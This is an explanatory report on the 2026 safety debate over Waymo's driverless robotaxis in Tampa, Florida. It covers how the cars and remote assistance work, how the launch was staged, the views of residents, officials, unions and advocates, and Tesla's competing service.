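# The public safety debate over Waymo's driverless cars in Tampa, 2026

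## What Waymo changed in Tampa, and when

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs robotaxis, which are driverless taxis that riders summon through an app. It started in 2009 as a secret project inside Google, according to the Associated Press' *Waymo robotaxis coming to Orlando. Tampa is on list for future expansion* (2026). By February 2026, as the company reported in *Advice, not control* (2026), it had 3,000 cars and was giving more than 400,000 rides a week, none of them yet in Tampa.

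Waymo brought its first cars to Tampa, on Florida's Gulf coast, in late 2025, with people driving them. On July 8, 2026, it announced that its cars there would soon drive with nobody at the wheel. The next day, *Waymo expansion* (DeVine, 2026), a report for the local television station FOX 13, ran under a headline about a "safety debate". Much of that debate depends on what the person at the wheel had been there to do, which depends on how the car drives.

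### How the car drives itself

Waymo calls its system of sensors, computers and software the Waymo Driver. Before the cars drive themselves in a new area, Waymo maps the streets in detail, including lane markers, curbs, crosswalks and stop signs. During a trip, the software compares sensor data with this map to find the car's exact position, because a GPS signal can drop out, according to Waymo's technology page. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo describes the map as "another input", a kind of memory that leaves the onboard computer free to deal with whatever is new since the mapping, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign.

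Lidar, cameras and radar do most of the sensing. Lidar fires millions of laser pulses in all directions and times their reflections to measure the shape and distance of surrounding objects in three dimensions. Cameras read signs and colors, since shape alone can't distinguish a red light from a green one. The Jaguar I-PACE, the electric car that Waymo first brought to Tampa, has 29 cameras. Radar measures how fast things are moving and keeps working in heavy rain and fog. The car also has microphones, partly to detect sirens. In a post on its newest hardware, Waymo (2026) wrote that the microphones often detect a siren and its direction of travel before the emergency vehicle comes into view.

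The software first uses all this to identify the pedestrians, cyclists, other vehicles and construction around the car. It then predicts several paths that each of them might take, and chooses a lane, a speed and a steering path for the car. A separate program checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, and can block one that risks a collision. For unusual scenes, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand after a crash, Waymo adds a model that interprets images and language together. That model is too slow to steer, so it only supplies hints. If the main computer fails, a second one brings the car to a stop. The brakes and steering also have backups.

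This is Waymo's account of its own design, so it is good evidence of what the engineers intended but much weaker evidence of how the cars behave in a Tampa downpour.

### What a specialist can do that remote staff cannot

During testing, a trained Waymo employee sits in the driver's seat. Waymo calls this person an autonomous specialist, but "safety driver" is more familiar. Snowden, describing Waymo's tests in Santa Monica, California, in 2023, said the specialist watched every movement of the car with hands about an inch from the steering wheel. The specialist can use the car's ordinary steering wheel and brake pedal without waiting for the software to signal a problem.

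Once the specialist has gone, people in an office still help the car, which Waymo calls remote assistance. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they organize such work, and Waymo's letter to Markey (2026) describes its process. When the software meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to an agent, who replies with information or a suggested path and then returns to a pool to wait for a request from another car. No agent watches a particular car throughout its trip. The software can reject the suggestion, and it has usually resolved the situation before an answer arrives.

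The exchange takes "a matter of seconds", and Waymo told Markey that it does not design these requests to help cars avoid collisions in real time. At 30 miles an hour a car covers 44 feet every second, so an agent who needed three seconds would be giving advice about a spot more than 130 feet back. Most of the delay is the time the agent takes to look at the screen and decide. Waymo gives a median one-way transmission time of 150 milliseconds from its American centers and 250 from those abroad.

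The agent also cannot drive the car, and Waymo wrote that it has never used remote driving. Its closest equivalent is a tool for moving a car that has stopped on a high-speed road, in the lane next to the shoulder. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move forward at 2 miles an hour, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. As of that February, Waymo had used the tool only in training. If the connection drops completely, the car has to find a safe place to pull over without help.

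About 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any given time, roughly half of them in the Philippines. If all 3,000 cars were out at once, there would be one agent for every 43 cars, which is workable only because the agents do not supervise the cars. How well this works is harder to judge from outside. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), Senator Markey found that none of the companies would disclose how often remote staff step in. Waymo told him that requests per mile had fallen over time, but withheld the figures as trade secrets. His office also disputed the companies' assurance that their cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff, citing a Waymo incident that the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal crash investigator, had examined.

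The person who was due to leave the car in Tampa was the only one who could act on a danger the software had missed entirely. Remote agents learn of a problem when the software flags it, and if the software misinterprets the road without detecting any uncertainty, it flags nothing until the car has hit something.

Waymo's answer to this is partly that the Waymo Driver, unlike human drivers, does not get tired or distracted. It also argues, in its ten lessons, that a system matures only when it has sole responsibility for the driving, because human supervision may "unconsciously smooth over" unfamiliar situations that unsupervised driving brings out. This is reasonable as engineering, but it also gives worried residents a reason for concern, since it implies that cars with nobody at the wheel will meet some situations for the first time on public streets.

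### The stages of a launch

Waymo enters a new city in steps. On November 20, 2025, the day it announced Tampa, its spokesperson Chris Bonelli described the early steps for Minneapolis in Axios' *Waymo debuts in Minneapolis* (2025). First, people drive the cars to map the streets and collect data. Next, the cars drive themselves with a specialist in the driver's seat. Once Waymo has "validated" its technology on the local streets, the specialist gets out and the cars are driverless, which Waymo calls "fully autonomous" or "rider-only". The remaining steps only change who may ride, from employees to members of the public whom Waymo invites, and then to anyone with the app.

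Validation is the most important step for safety, but outsiders see little of it. *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025), a Waymo post marking the start of driverless driving in Miami, describes how the company compares its cars' performance in a new city with a proven baseline. If Waymo finds local peculiarities, it adjusts the software and tests the result in simulation and on the road. The post gives no score that the cars must reach before the specialist leaves. It calls removing the specialist "routine", which is a claim about Waymo's experience elsewhere and doesn't by itself show how the cars were performing in Tampa.

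In Tampa, Waymo removed the specialist from its cars before opening rides to the public. Claims Journal's *Waymo Continues to Broaden US Robotaxi Footprint* (2025) described the opposite order, with restricted public access coming before fully driverless rides.

### Tampa from November 2025 to the summer of 2026

On November 20, 2025, Waymo announced in *From the road* (2025), its series of short blog posts, that it would bring a fleet of Jaguar I-PACEs to Tampa "in the coming days" and begin preparing for public riders. It gave no opening date. The Florida radio station WIOD reported in *Waymo Expanding Self-Driving Taxi Program To Tampa* (2025) that human drivers would first collect data.

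Waymo's cars were on Tampa streets by December 16, when FOX 13 published *Waymo rolls out driverless cars on Tampa streets* (2025). The title is misleading, because the report describes white Jaguars mapping roads across the city, and people drive the cars during mapping. WIOD published *Waymo Begins Driverless Vehicle Testing On Tampa Streets* (2025) a day later, but the article also said that some of the cars might have trained safety staff aboard.

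Waymo's cars in Tampa had human drivers at first, according to two accounts from February 2026. The Associated Press wrote that Waymo had begun testing and mapping there with "driver-operated vehicles", and Muller (2026), in *Axios Tampa Bay*, also reported that human-operated cars were doing the mapping. Waymo would hardly have announced in July that driverless cars were about to start if they had already been running in December.

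"Driverless" can mean a car built to drive without a person or one that is doing so now, and the two are easy to confuse. Waymo's own wording can also confuse a casual reader. In July 2026 it described a new Hyundai model as "autonomously driving, with an autonomous specialist present", whereas "fully autonomous" means that the driver's seat is empty.

At some point between December and July, the Tampa cars must have switched from human drivers to driving themselves under a specialist's supervision. Neither Waymo nor the local press seems to have dated that step, so it is unclear how many months of supervised self-driving the city got. In late February, a Waymo spokesperson told Muller only that there was no news on when the public could ride.

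The hardware may also have changed. WIOD reported in November that Tampa would start with the fifth-generation Waymo Driver and get the sixth later. Shortly before public rides began, Waymo's marketing chief said in *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) that the three launches brought its "newest vehicle platform and next-generation driver" to more people. The sixth generation has fewer than half as many cameras as the fifth, but they are sharper. The Jaguars that residents saw over the winter may therefore have differed from the cars that later picked them up.

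### What Waymo promised on July 8

The argument started with one item in another short post, Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Waymo wrote that it "will soon begin driving fully autonomously, without a human specialist behind the wheel" in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver. The first trips would be for employees, and the company expected to welcome the public "soon". The post gives no start date, number of cars or driving area for Tampa, and no results from the months with specialists aboard.

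The change was due soon. Metzger (2026) reported in *No-mo drivers* that Waymo planned to start in Denver "in a matter of weeks". In Tampa, coverage almost immediately blurred the difference between announcing the change and making it. According to the summary of DeVine's July 9 report, people's next rideshare "could arrive completely empty". This was not yet true for ordinary residents, because only employees were to ride at first. The same summary correctly described the change as the next phase of local testing.

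The date of Waymo's first driverless trip in Tampa does not appear to be on record. The earliest firm report is from August 12, when the journalist Camila Jose Gomez (2026) wrote in *Driverless cars have touched down in Tampa. Here's what to know* that driverless Waymo rides were already available, but only to Alphabet employees, as the last stage before opening to the public. The first trip therefore took place in the five weeks between the July 8 post and that report. Tesla had opened its own robotaxi service in Tampa the week before Gomez's report, with cars that rely on cameras and use no lidar, so a remark about "driverless cars" in the city from August onward may refer to either company.

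Waymo opened its service to the first invited riders on September 1, 2026, according to Business Observer's *Waymo's driverless taxis now picking up riders in Tampa* (2026). It opened the service to everyone on October 14 and announced this the same day in *From the road* (2026).

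## What Tampa residents and officials said before July 2026

Linda Swann, a ride-share driver in Tampa, was preparing for robotaxis ten months before Waymo announced that it would bring any to the city. In January 2025 she told The Alligator, the University of Florida's independent student newspaper, that she had started moving off Uber and Lyft about six months earlier (*Florida ride-share industry to see automated disruption*, 2025). Swann, then 64, had driven for the two apps for three years and now had her own clients and kept everything they paid her. It saddened her that many other drivers had no other income. The article does not quote her about crashes.

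Jobs were part of the local argument from early on, and much of what people said before July 2026 mixed worries about jobs with worries about safety. It helps to separate the two, because better driving would ease only the worries about safety.

### Travelers at the airport, November 2025

On or about November 20, 2025, the day Waymo announced its plans for Tampa, television reporter Blake Phillips asked travelers at Tampa International Airport whether they would consider getting into a car with no human driver. Five of them appear in Tampa Bay 28's *Waymo bringing self-driving car service to Tampa* (2025).

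Chris Farrell said "absolutely not" to riding for now. He wanted Waymo to figure the technology out first and might ride in "another 10 years maybe". Another, unnamed traveler distrusted "the robots". Carol Howard, apparently one of a few who had seen Waymo's cars in California, thought it would be nice to go anywhere without a driver. Jody Sacone said Waymos passed her home in Austin, Texas, every day and caused no trouble that she knew of, except that they sometimes "get hung up" when something odd happens on a busy downtown street. Don Frazier, who worked in transportation, said driverless cars would "probably put me out of business if everybody had that".

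The station wrote that "many residents" were skeptical, but these interviews cannot support that claim. Phillips spoke to travelers, at least one of whom lived in another state, and the report does not give the others' home towns. The broadcast included five people who happened to be at an airport and agreed to talk, so their answers cannot show what share of Tampa residents held either view.

The interviews are still useful because they record people's reasons. Farrell's objection would weaken if the cars built up a long, good record, but Frazier's would get stronger, since a robotaxi that works well is a more serious competitor. Only Sacone described living with the cars, and she complained that they stop when they can't handle a situation. Phillips's question was only about riding in a Waymo, which anyone can decline, but people who never hail one may still have to cross the street in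 front of one.

### The mayor and a road safety campaigner

Tampa's mayor, Jane Castor, supported the plan from the first day. In a statement that Waymo (2025) published with its announcement, she said the technology could give people more ways to get around "while reducing crashes and congestion". She told Tampa Bay 28 that transportation was the city's "Achilles heel" and said, "The more automated vehicles we have, the less congestion we'll have."

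People can test the first half of her claim against the crash data Waymo publishes. The half about congestion has much less support, and neither report gives any evidence for it. A robotaxi with one passenger takes up as much road as any other car with one passenger, and it also drives empty between trips. Robotaxis could still reduce traffic, for example if they caused fewer crashes that block lanes, or if people used them to reach a bus they would otherwise have skipped. But simply adding automated cars, to use Castor's phrase, could just as well make congestion worse.

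The city played a modest part in the launch. WIOD reported that officials were working with Waymo on safety protocols and preparing infrastructure for testing, but did not say what either involved. City officials told another station, WTSP, that private enterprise would pay for everything and that residents might wait a year for a ride. The first invited riders waited a little over nine months.

Waymo's announcement also included a statement from Irv Slosberg, who chairs Dori Saves Lives, a road safety group named after his daughter, who died in a traffic crash. He welcomed Waymo to Florida as "a partner in the fight to end traffic fatalities". His argument starts from the deaths that ordinary driving already causes, which none of the quoted travelers brought up. That is a fair starting point, since a new kind of car can be imperfect and still be an improvement. But the argument needs evidence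 that the cars crash less, and Slosberg's statement offers none. Waymo chose both endorsements for its own post, so they don't show how many people agreed.

### What the unions objected to

Creative Loafing Tampa Bay, the local alternative newspaper, gave critics more space. Its article from around the time of the announcement, which also included WTSP's exchange with the city, reported that people elsewhere had criticized Waymo as a danger to the public and a threat to publicly run transit. It also reported that two unions, the Teamsters and the Transport Workers Union, had accused Waymo of threatening their members' jobs.

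None of the union members it quoted was speaking about Tampa. John Samuelsen, president of the Transport Workers Union, was responding to Waymo's expansion to New York when he said the cars would "turn pedestrians into cannon fodder" and block streets for emergency crews. In the same statement, he said the company's goal was to "replace rideshare drivers, taxi drivers, and transit workers with robots". Abby O'Brien, a paramedic and Teamster who takes patients to hospitals in Boston, said that if robotaxis blocked an ambulance, froze in place or failed to yield, "they could kill people".

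A union whose members stand to lose work has a reason to play up the dangers, and Samuelsen's phrase "cannon fodder" seems to do that. O'Brien's point holds regardless of her motive. She described a stopped car blocking an ambulance, which is a specific failure that a city can look for and count. Sacone had seen something similar in Austin, though she considered it a nuisance.

Waymo's reply on jobs was vaguer. Its spokesperson Ethan Teicher had told Axios that "autonomous vehicles, professional drivers, and the wider ecosystem will thrive together". The quoted statement is a prediction, with no figures and no commitment to drivers. People interviewed by The Alligator in January gave better arguments for the same conclusion. Andy Esteller, an Uber driver in Gainesville, pointed out that human drivers bring their own cars, so Uber doesn't pay for gas, insurance or maintenance. Xiang Yan, a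 transportation researcher at the University of Florida, also doubted that robotaxis would replace human drivers entirely, but he saw no advantage that current Uber and Lyft drivers would have over them. If Yan is right, some drivers could keep working while someone like Swann still loses most of her income.

The transit objection is harder to assess because Creative Loafing mentions it without explaining it. Critics presumably fear that people who switch from buses to robotaxis will reduce fare revenue and weaken the case for running the buses. Creative Loafing noted that Waymo had offered incentives for people to use both.

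### A council chairman and an engineer, December 2025

In mid-December, while Waymo was mapping the city, FOX 13 asked two local figures about its cars. Alan Clendenin, chairman of the Tampa City Council, had ridden in Waymos on a business trip to Los Angeles, once for about 45 minutes. He called it "very interesting" and a glimpse of Tampa's future, but said that the state, not the city, regulates such services.

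A politician who has ridden in a Waymo is better informed than one who hasn't, but an uneventful ride provides very little evidence about serious crashes, because human drivers also finish nearly every 45-minute trip without one.

Tansel Yucelen, a professor of mechanical and aerospace engineering at the University of South Florida in Tampa, said a driverless ride might still feel different because it asks people to move their trust "from a human they can see to a technical system" that they can't see. A passenger in an ordinary taxi can notice that the driver is yawning or looking at a phone, but a Waymo passenger has to rely on test results and crash records, most of which come from the company.

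This is a more exact version of "I just don't trust the robots", and it doesn't assume that the robots drive badly. Yucelen did not oppose Waymo's arrival, calling it a "significant milestone" that put the region among a few cities "effectively serving as test beds" for large-scale automated transport. Yucelen evidently meant this as praise, but residents who had never agreed to live in a test bed could take it less favorably.

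### Fear of crashes and fear of lost jobs

In March 2026 the University of California San Diego released research on people's concerns about robotaxis. The numbers do not quite support the summary in Axios' *Why Waymo could face roadblocks*, which said that people were more worried about losing jobs to robotaxis than about safety.

UC San Diego's *Americans Don’t Just Fear Driverless Cars Will Crash* describes a new analysis by Behram Wali, who studies urban planning there, and colleagues. They used answers that the Pew Research Center collected from 4,631 American adults in the first week of November 2021. About 85% said that ride-hailing and delivery drivers would lose their jobs if driverless cars became widespread. More than 46% expected the cars to widen the gap between rich and poor, while about 6% expected them to narrow it. More than 62% said they probably or definitely would not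 want to ride in one. The Star's *Robotaxis could see ‘public backlash’ amid job loss fears, study says* (2026) added that over 70% either thought the cars were a bad idea for society or were unsure.

The 85% figure is for a prediction that drivers will lose jobs. Someone can expect those losses without worrying much about them, or even think them worth it. The 62% figure is about willingness to ride, which may depend on many things, including fear of a crash. Neither question measures how much people worry about jobs compared with safety, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show which worry is greater. Wali was more careful when he told Axios that economic and social anxieties, "rather than just safety concerns", anchor the public's attitude.

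The study is more useful for showing that people can worry about the economic effects of automated vehicles without being afraid to ride in them. People with more education, higher incomes and more knowledge of the vehicles tended to be more willing to ride, but they were also more likely to believe that the technology would hurt jobs and worsen inequality. Lower-income and rural respondents were less willing to ride and also had strong economic worries.

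All of this describes the whole country four years before Waymo came to Tampa, when far fewer Americans had ever seen a car with nobody in it. Attitudes may depend a good deal on whether people have seen one. InsideEVs reported on a newer survey of more than 3,000 consumers, in which most people in cities without Waymo were skeptical and people in cities with it seemed to be warming to the cars. The few interviews in Tampa fit this pattern, since Howard, Sacone and Clendenin had all come across Waymos elsewhere and were all fairly relaxed about them. Familiarity may calm people, though it would not help Frazier's business. Waymo may also start in places that are friendlier to it, and these explanations can't be separated with a survey taken at one time.

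### The planning board's questions, May 5, 2026

Before July, Waymo gave local officials its fullest recorded answers on May 5, 2026, when its representative John Tufts spoke to the Hillsborough Transportation Planning Organization (TPO), which plans roads and transit in Tampa's county. The Hillsborough TPO's *December TPO Agenda Packet* (2025) had already included an article about Waymo's plans for Central Florida. The May session was probably not devoted to Waymo, since Hoodline's *Tampa's Transit Turf War* (2026) describes a special session on the same day about dividing seats on a merged regional board.

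Citizen Portal's *Waymo tells Hillsborough TPO it is mapping Tampa* (2026) appears to be the only detailed public account of the meeting. It was written by an AI system and carries a warning that it may contain mistakes. It names no board members and often leaves unclear whether a member asked about something or Tufts raised it himself, so its details are best treated as probable.

Tufts was most definite about where the cars would drive. Waymo would start with a service area of roughly 40 to 60 square miles centered on downtown. A circle of that size would extend about four miles from its center. The cars would use only surface streets in the first phase, and driving on interstates would need more testing and development. This would keep the cars away from highway speeds at first, but concentrate them where they were most likely to meet pedestrians and cyclists.

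On liability, he said that Waymo reports all its accidents to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal agency that investigates vehicle defects, and that its cars can receive citations, as other road users can. A cyclist hit by an empty car would also need to know whose insurance pays and whom to sue if it doesn't, but the account covers neither.

Tufts said Waymo trains first responders, police can move a car themselves, and the company has staff at all hours who can get a car off the road. Tampa's fire and police departments examined one of the cars in February, according to Tampa Bay 28's *Tampa officials get firsthand look at Waymo vehicles ahead of launch*. Whether O'Brien's worry about ambulances is warranted depends on how long it takes to remove a car, and the summary gives no figure.

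When members pressed him on fares and waiting times, he said Waymo's prices were competitive with ride-hailing but varied in new markets, and he gave no detailed figures. He said the company would control waits by managing how quickly it let riders in. That is a sensible way to start, but short waits for the people admitted would not show how well the service could meet demand from the whole city.

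Tufts also told the board that Waymo could share data on potholes with local governments through partners such as the navigation app Waze, and that its cars could carry people to and from transit stops. He stressed the benefit for people who cannot drive, including blind and elderly riders. The rides to transit stops could partly address the fear that robotaxis will take riders from buses, but in this account they were still an idea, and no local agency had signed up.

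Tufts cited Waymo's national safety record, saying that its cars had 92 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse. That figure came from other cities, because Waymo had not yet begun driverless operation in Tampa. Citizen Portal reports no questions about how the cars were performing on Tampa's streets or what result would persuade Waymo to remove the specialist, though the software may have missed one. Tufts said that a specialist was still in the car, that Waymo was collecting data rather than launching immediately, and that it had not set a date for public rides. He offered board members individual meetings with the company's staff, and the board was to keep asking for data. Nine weeks later, Waymo announced that the specialists would soon leave the cars.

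## The July 2026 announcement and the reaction in Tampa

Waymo announced on July 8, 2026 that its Tampa cars would soon drive with no one in the driver's seat. It opened the post, which did not mention safety, with a joke about keeping its "proverbial foot on the pedal" over summer break. It said the new cities would join a network that runs around the clock, and it asked people to download the app.

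At 10:12 the next evening, FOX 13 published DeVine's report, adapted from its television broadcast, as "Waymo expansion: Driverless robotaxi rollout in Tampa sparks safety debate". "Sparks" overstates the announcement's role, because travelers, union members and an engineer had voiced most of the familiar worries by the end of 2025. The new element in July was that the change was weeks away. The headline shows that a Tampa newsroom thought safety was the story, but not how many residents objected. No poll of the city from that summer appears to be on record.

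The same day, *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026), from Tampa's NewsRadio WFLA, mentioned Waymo's plans for Tampa alongside a federal warning that robotaxis must not obstruct first responders, a recall of nearly 3,900 Waymo cars over freeway construction zones, and earlier trouble with flooded roads. The station's parent company produced the text as national news, with AI assistance. It quotes nobody in Tampa, and the only hazard it connects to a particular new city is snow in Denver.

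### Tesla's cars reached riders first

By July 4, four days before Waymo's post, Tesla had also listed Tampa and Orlando as future robotaxi cities, according to *Tesla expands robotaxi service to small section of Miami* (Chen, 2026).

Tesla's robotaxi service, which used Model Y SUVs, opened in both cities later that month. FOX 13 Tampa Bay's *Tesla Robotaxi launches driverless ride service in Tampa* put the Tampa service area at between 25 and 45 square miles. The area covered downtown, Ybor City, Tampa Heights, West Tampa and part of East Tampa, but not South Tampa or the airport. Waymo's planned area was also centered on downtown, so pedestrians there were likely to encounter both companies' cars.

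Tesla did not say how many cars it had in Tampa, and there may have been very few. In CleanTechnica's *Tesla Robotaxi & Waymo Both Expanding Into Tampa, Florida!*, Paul Fosse, a Tesla shareholder, described trying to get a ride for an hour on Tuesday, July 21, and seeing only a message about high demand. He pointed out that this could mean ten people wanted one car or a hundred people wanted ten. He took two rides the following Sunday and was "very impressed", but guessed that the zone covered only about 5% of the places a person like him would want to go.

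Fosse also came across a Waymo that Sunday. It was an Ojai, built by the Chinese carmaker Zeekr, so the Jaguars that had mapped the city over the winter were no longer the only Waymos in Tampa. Only Waymo employees could ride in it.

The most detailed local article of the summer was Gomez's guide to driverless cars for the Tampa Bay Times. The copy on the Tampa Bay Beacons site is dated August 12, but Gomez writes that Tesla's cars had arrived "last week", so the guide was probably written in late July. If so, the employees' driverless rides it mentions had begun within about three weeks of Waymo's announcement.

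Tesla was the only company offering the public driverless rides in Tampa for roughly six weeks, until Waymo admitted its first invited riders on September 1. During that time, Waymo carried only its own staff.

Tesla's and Waymo's services were harder to tell apart because Tesla calls its own "Robotaxi", which is also the ordinary word for any driverless taxi. In the guide, which mostly follows Tesla's usage, a "Robotaxi" seats three passengers and a "Waymo" seats four.

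Tesla's and Waymo's cars use different sensors, which matters to the safety argument. Tesla relies on cameras and software, and the guide quotes Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, calling lidar "lame" in 2019. The theory is that a car should be able to drive by sight, as people do. But people also have trouble seeing in fog, so the comparison isn't very reassuring, and a second kind of sensor may still work when the first one doesn't. FOX 13 Tampa Bay listed Waymo's sensors as lidar, radar and sonar, leaving out its cameras.

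Once Waymo and Tesla were both in Tampa, evidence about one could easily be mistaken for evidence about the other. On whether driverless cars are safe, the guide cites a finding by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers. That finding is not evidence that Teslas are safe, and doubts about camera-only cars like Tesla's do not necessarily apply to Waymo's.

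### How the city responded

Gomez described city officials as "cautiously optimistic". Brandon Campbell, who directs Tampa's mobility department, said Waymo had done more outreach than Tesla. Waymo had shown officials its timelines and planned service areas, and it had trained police officers and firefighters to deal with a driverless car in an emergency. Campbell knew of no meetings between local leaders and Tesla.

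The training was probably the February session at which Tampa's fire and police departments examined a Waymo. The fire department sent its executive staff, according to Tampa Bay 28. Senior staff can write procedures and pass them on, but the firefighters who respond to a Waymo blocking an intersection may not have attended, and it is unclear how widely the training had been shared by July.

Campbell said the city could not regulate either company but wanted to be as intentional as possible, and that its approach would depend on "how willing they are to engage with us". The city's position was weak because a company could earn some goodwill by sharing its plans but could also launch without sharing anything, as Tesla had just done.

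The only concrete safety measure Campbell described was the city's usual day-to-day monitoring of reported crashes. This would catch collisions that lead someone to call the police, but not a car that stops in a traffic lane for ten minutes without hitting anything. A traveler from Austin had complained about such stops in November, and a Boston paramedic had feared them. Tampa could log them too, for instance from the calls of police and fire crews, but the guide mentions no such plan. Crash reports will also take a long time to become informative, because a small fleet will have few crashes in its first months whether it drives well or badly.

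Mayor Jane Castor, who had welcomed Waymo in November, said in a statement that the city was excited about technology that "can make transportation safer, more convenient, and more accessible". She gave no figures in the statement and did not say what results would change her mind. The part the guide quotes does not mention congestion, which she had stressed in November.

The airport had more bargaining power than the city because the companies apparently need its agreement to use its roads. Joshua Gillin, an airport spokesperson, said Waymo was still negotiating and Tesla had not started talks.

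### Farrah's case for the cars

Jeff Farrah, chief executive of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, gave the fullest defense of driverless cars in the Tampa coverage that summer. His association advocates for companies such as Tesla and Waymo. In Gomez's report, he made a few arguments, some much stronger than others.

Farrah first said that the cars' sensors detect things several football fields ahead and that the software decides how to respond. If a child followed a ball into the street, Farrah said, the car would stop because of the "marriage" of software and hardware. This example describes what the engineers want the car to do. A good human driver also slows down for the ball before any child appears. Testing is needed to show how reliably a given car does so, and the guide cites no test.

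Farrah's better argument was that an autonomous car is never impaired or distracted, a point Waymo also makes. Removing those causes of crashes could save many lives even if the cars were only average in other respects. But the cars can still make other kinds of mistakes. Gomez had just listed footage from big cities of driverless cars heading against traffic, into construction zones and into flooded roads.

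Finally, Farrah argued that the cars keep improving because what one of them learns passes to the whole network, while people "don't tend to get much better as drivers over time". His claim about people is too strong, since teenagers crash far more often than drivers in their thirties, so most people must improve for a while. Still, no person can learn from the experience of thousands of other drivers as fully as a fleet can. Engineers have to notice a mistake, change the software and test the change before the other cars benefit.

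Cars in a fleet can share faults as well as lessons. If one person misreads a construction zone, the drivers behind may still get it right, but Waymo had to recall nearly 3,900 cars because its software misread freeway construction zones. Farrah's argument is therefore a better reason to expect the cars to be safer in the long run than to trust them when service starts in a new city.

### Does the hurricane question apply to Waymo?

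Donald Slavik, an attorney who sued Tesla in the first jury trial over its Autopilot driver-assistance system, told Gomez that Tesla's reliance on cameras was a cause for concern and that the system could have problems in rainstorms and fog. He also asked, "If there's a hurricane coming, what do you do?"

Slavik was talking about Tesla, so it would be wrong to quote the question as a criticism of Waymo. The question is still worth asking about Waymo because it combines concerns about what the car can see and who makes the decisions.

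Waymo has a fairly good but incomplete answer to the first worry: its cars have radar to fall back on when the cameras can't see. Rain also scatters lidar's laser pulses, and detecting the vehicle ahead in a downpour doesn't show how deep the water is. NewsRadio WFLA noted that Waymo had already halted service in some places after its cars drove into flooded roads.

The second worry applies to both companies. "You don't have a human making judgments on things," Slavik said, and after July that was also true of Waymo's cars. In a storm, many cars could have trouble interpreting their surroundings at the same time, and all of them would need help from the same small pool of remote agents. The storm could also cut the cars' connection to those agents, and a car might then pull over on a street about to flood.

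In an actual hurricane, the simple solution is to take the cars off the road. Forecasters usually see a hurricane coming days ahead, so people at the company have time to make that decision for the whole fleet. Cars parked in a garage on high ground would not have to handle storm surge. This would work equally well for Tesla. But it would take the service away from people who had come to depend on it, including the blind and elderly riders Waymo's representative mentioned in May, who might need a ride most during an evacuation.

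Ordinary summer weather is probably the harder test. A thunderstorm can flood a Tampa underpass within minutes, while cars are already carrying passengers, and staff may not have time to take the cars off the streets. Slavik's objection therefore applies to Waymo in a narrower form, as a question of how quickly the company can recognize a local flood and keep its cars away from it. The guide gives no answer from either company. Tesla did not respond to the newspaper's questions, and the guide quotes a general assurance from Waymo's website that the Waymo Driver is "always alert".

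Slavik also said "you can't teach a computer everything", which is also true of human drivers, some of whom drive into floodwater every year. The relevant comparison is how often driverless cars and human drivers each do this, and neither Slavik nor Farrah gave a figure. Neither was neutral, since Slavik had sued Tesla and Farrah represents the industry.

### Several different worries

On August 19, Gomez wrote in *Waymo eyes expansion into Pinellas County* (2026) that both companies had "fielded questions about their safety". "Safety" covered several worries, and evidence that eases one may not ease another.

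| Concern | What people pointed to in July and August | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | Musk's remark that one injury would make worldwide news; the 68% figure for Waymo | Crash rates per mile, separately for each company |
| Odd behavior | Cars driving against traffic; dead batteries in San Francisco | Counts of stalls and traffic violations |
| Weather | Slavik on Tesla's cameras; cars in flooded roads | Rules for suspending service, and results in heavy rain |
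| Emergencies | A Waymo that blocked an ambulance after a mass shooting in Austin | The time it takes to move a stopped car |
| Accountability | Campbell's remark that the city cannot regulate the companies | Clear law on penalties and liability |
| Trust | The lack of a human making judgments | Open records, and perhaps experience of riding |

Odd behavior is the most mixed of these. Some of it is only a nuisance, as when Waymos in San Francisco sat in traffic until their batteries died and had to be towed. Gomez's guide mentions this alongside the death of KitKat, a tabby that lived in a San Francisco shop and was killed after going under a Waymo. A count of police-reported crashes would very likely miss that fatal collision. Both stories are easy to picture and retell, which may be why people remember them longer than they remember a percentage.

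Accountability got little attention in Tampa that summer. Musk gave one reason to expect care when he said regulators would "immediately clamp down" if Tesla's cars injured even one person. Fear of regulators gives a company a motive to prevent injuries, but a much weaker one to avoid blocking a street, which seldom makes headlines. Musk's reasoning also assumes that some regulator is ready to act. Neither the guide nor the account of the planning board's May meeting specifies who would pay after a crash.

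Few people were judging from experience whether to trust driverless cars. FOX 13 Tampa Bay cited a survey in which only 5% of Americans had ever ridden in one. The rest had to rely on other people's videos, the companies' statistics and the news, which in Tampa was often about two companies at once.

### Whether anyone organized against Waymo

There appears to be no record of an organized campaign against Waymo in Tampa in July or August 2026, or of public statements from the city's cycling or disability groups. Members of these groups had more at stake than most people, cyclists because the first routes would run along surface streets and disabled people because Waymo cited them as beneficiaries. The unions that had criticized Waymo the previous November were speaking about other cities. The lack of recorded opposition doesn't prove that people were content, since they may have complained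 where reporters didn't look.

Waymo has faced organized opposition in Philadelphia. On May 12, 2026, about 100 people rallied outside City Hall before a council hearing, according to WHYY's *Philadelphia officials question city’s lack of power over driverless cars* (2026). A coalition of religious leaders, labor unions and ride-share drivers joined members of the City Council in demanding that Pennsylvania's transportation department stop Waymo in the city. They cited concerns about safety and jobs, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Activists and City Council want Waymo stopped in Philadelphia* (2026).

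Tampa may have stayed quiet because any local opponents had no obvious ally in office. The mayor was in favor, and the council chairman had spoken warmly of his rides in Los Angeles. Philadelphia's campaigners, by contrast, had allies in office. The Tampa council's inability to act is a less likely explanation, because Philadelphia's officials also had little power over the cars and protested about that, among other things.

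The closest thing to official pressure came from St. Petersburg, across the bay. City spokesperson Samantha Bequer told Gomez that Waymo met with the city's transportation department on August 11 and said it was interested in bringing its cars to Pinellas County. Connor reports in *Council to explore autonomous vehicle safety standards* that the St. Petersburg City Council voted unanimously later that month to explore rules for autonomous vehicles. Council member Corey Givens Jr. saw many benefits in the technology but wanted rules in place if a service came to the city. The council was seeking conditions rather than trying to keep Waymo out, and it acted before Waymo had offered any public rides there. State law determines whether a Florida city may impose such conditions.

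## Why Tampa cannot set its own rules for driverless cars

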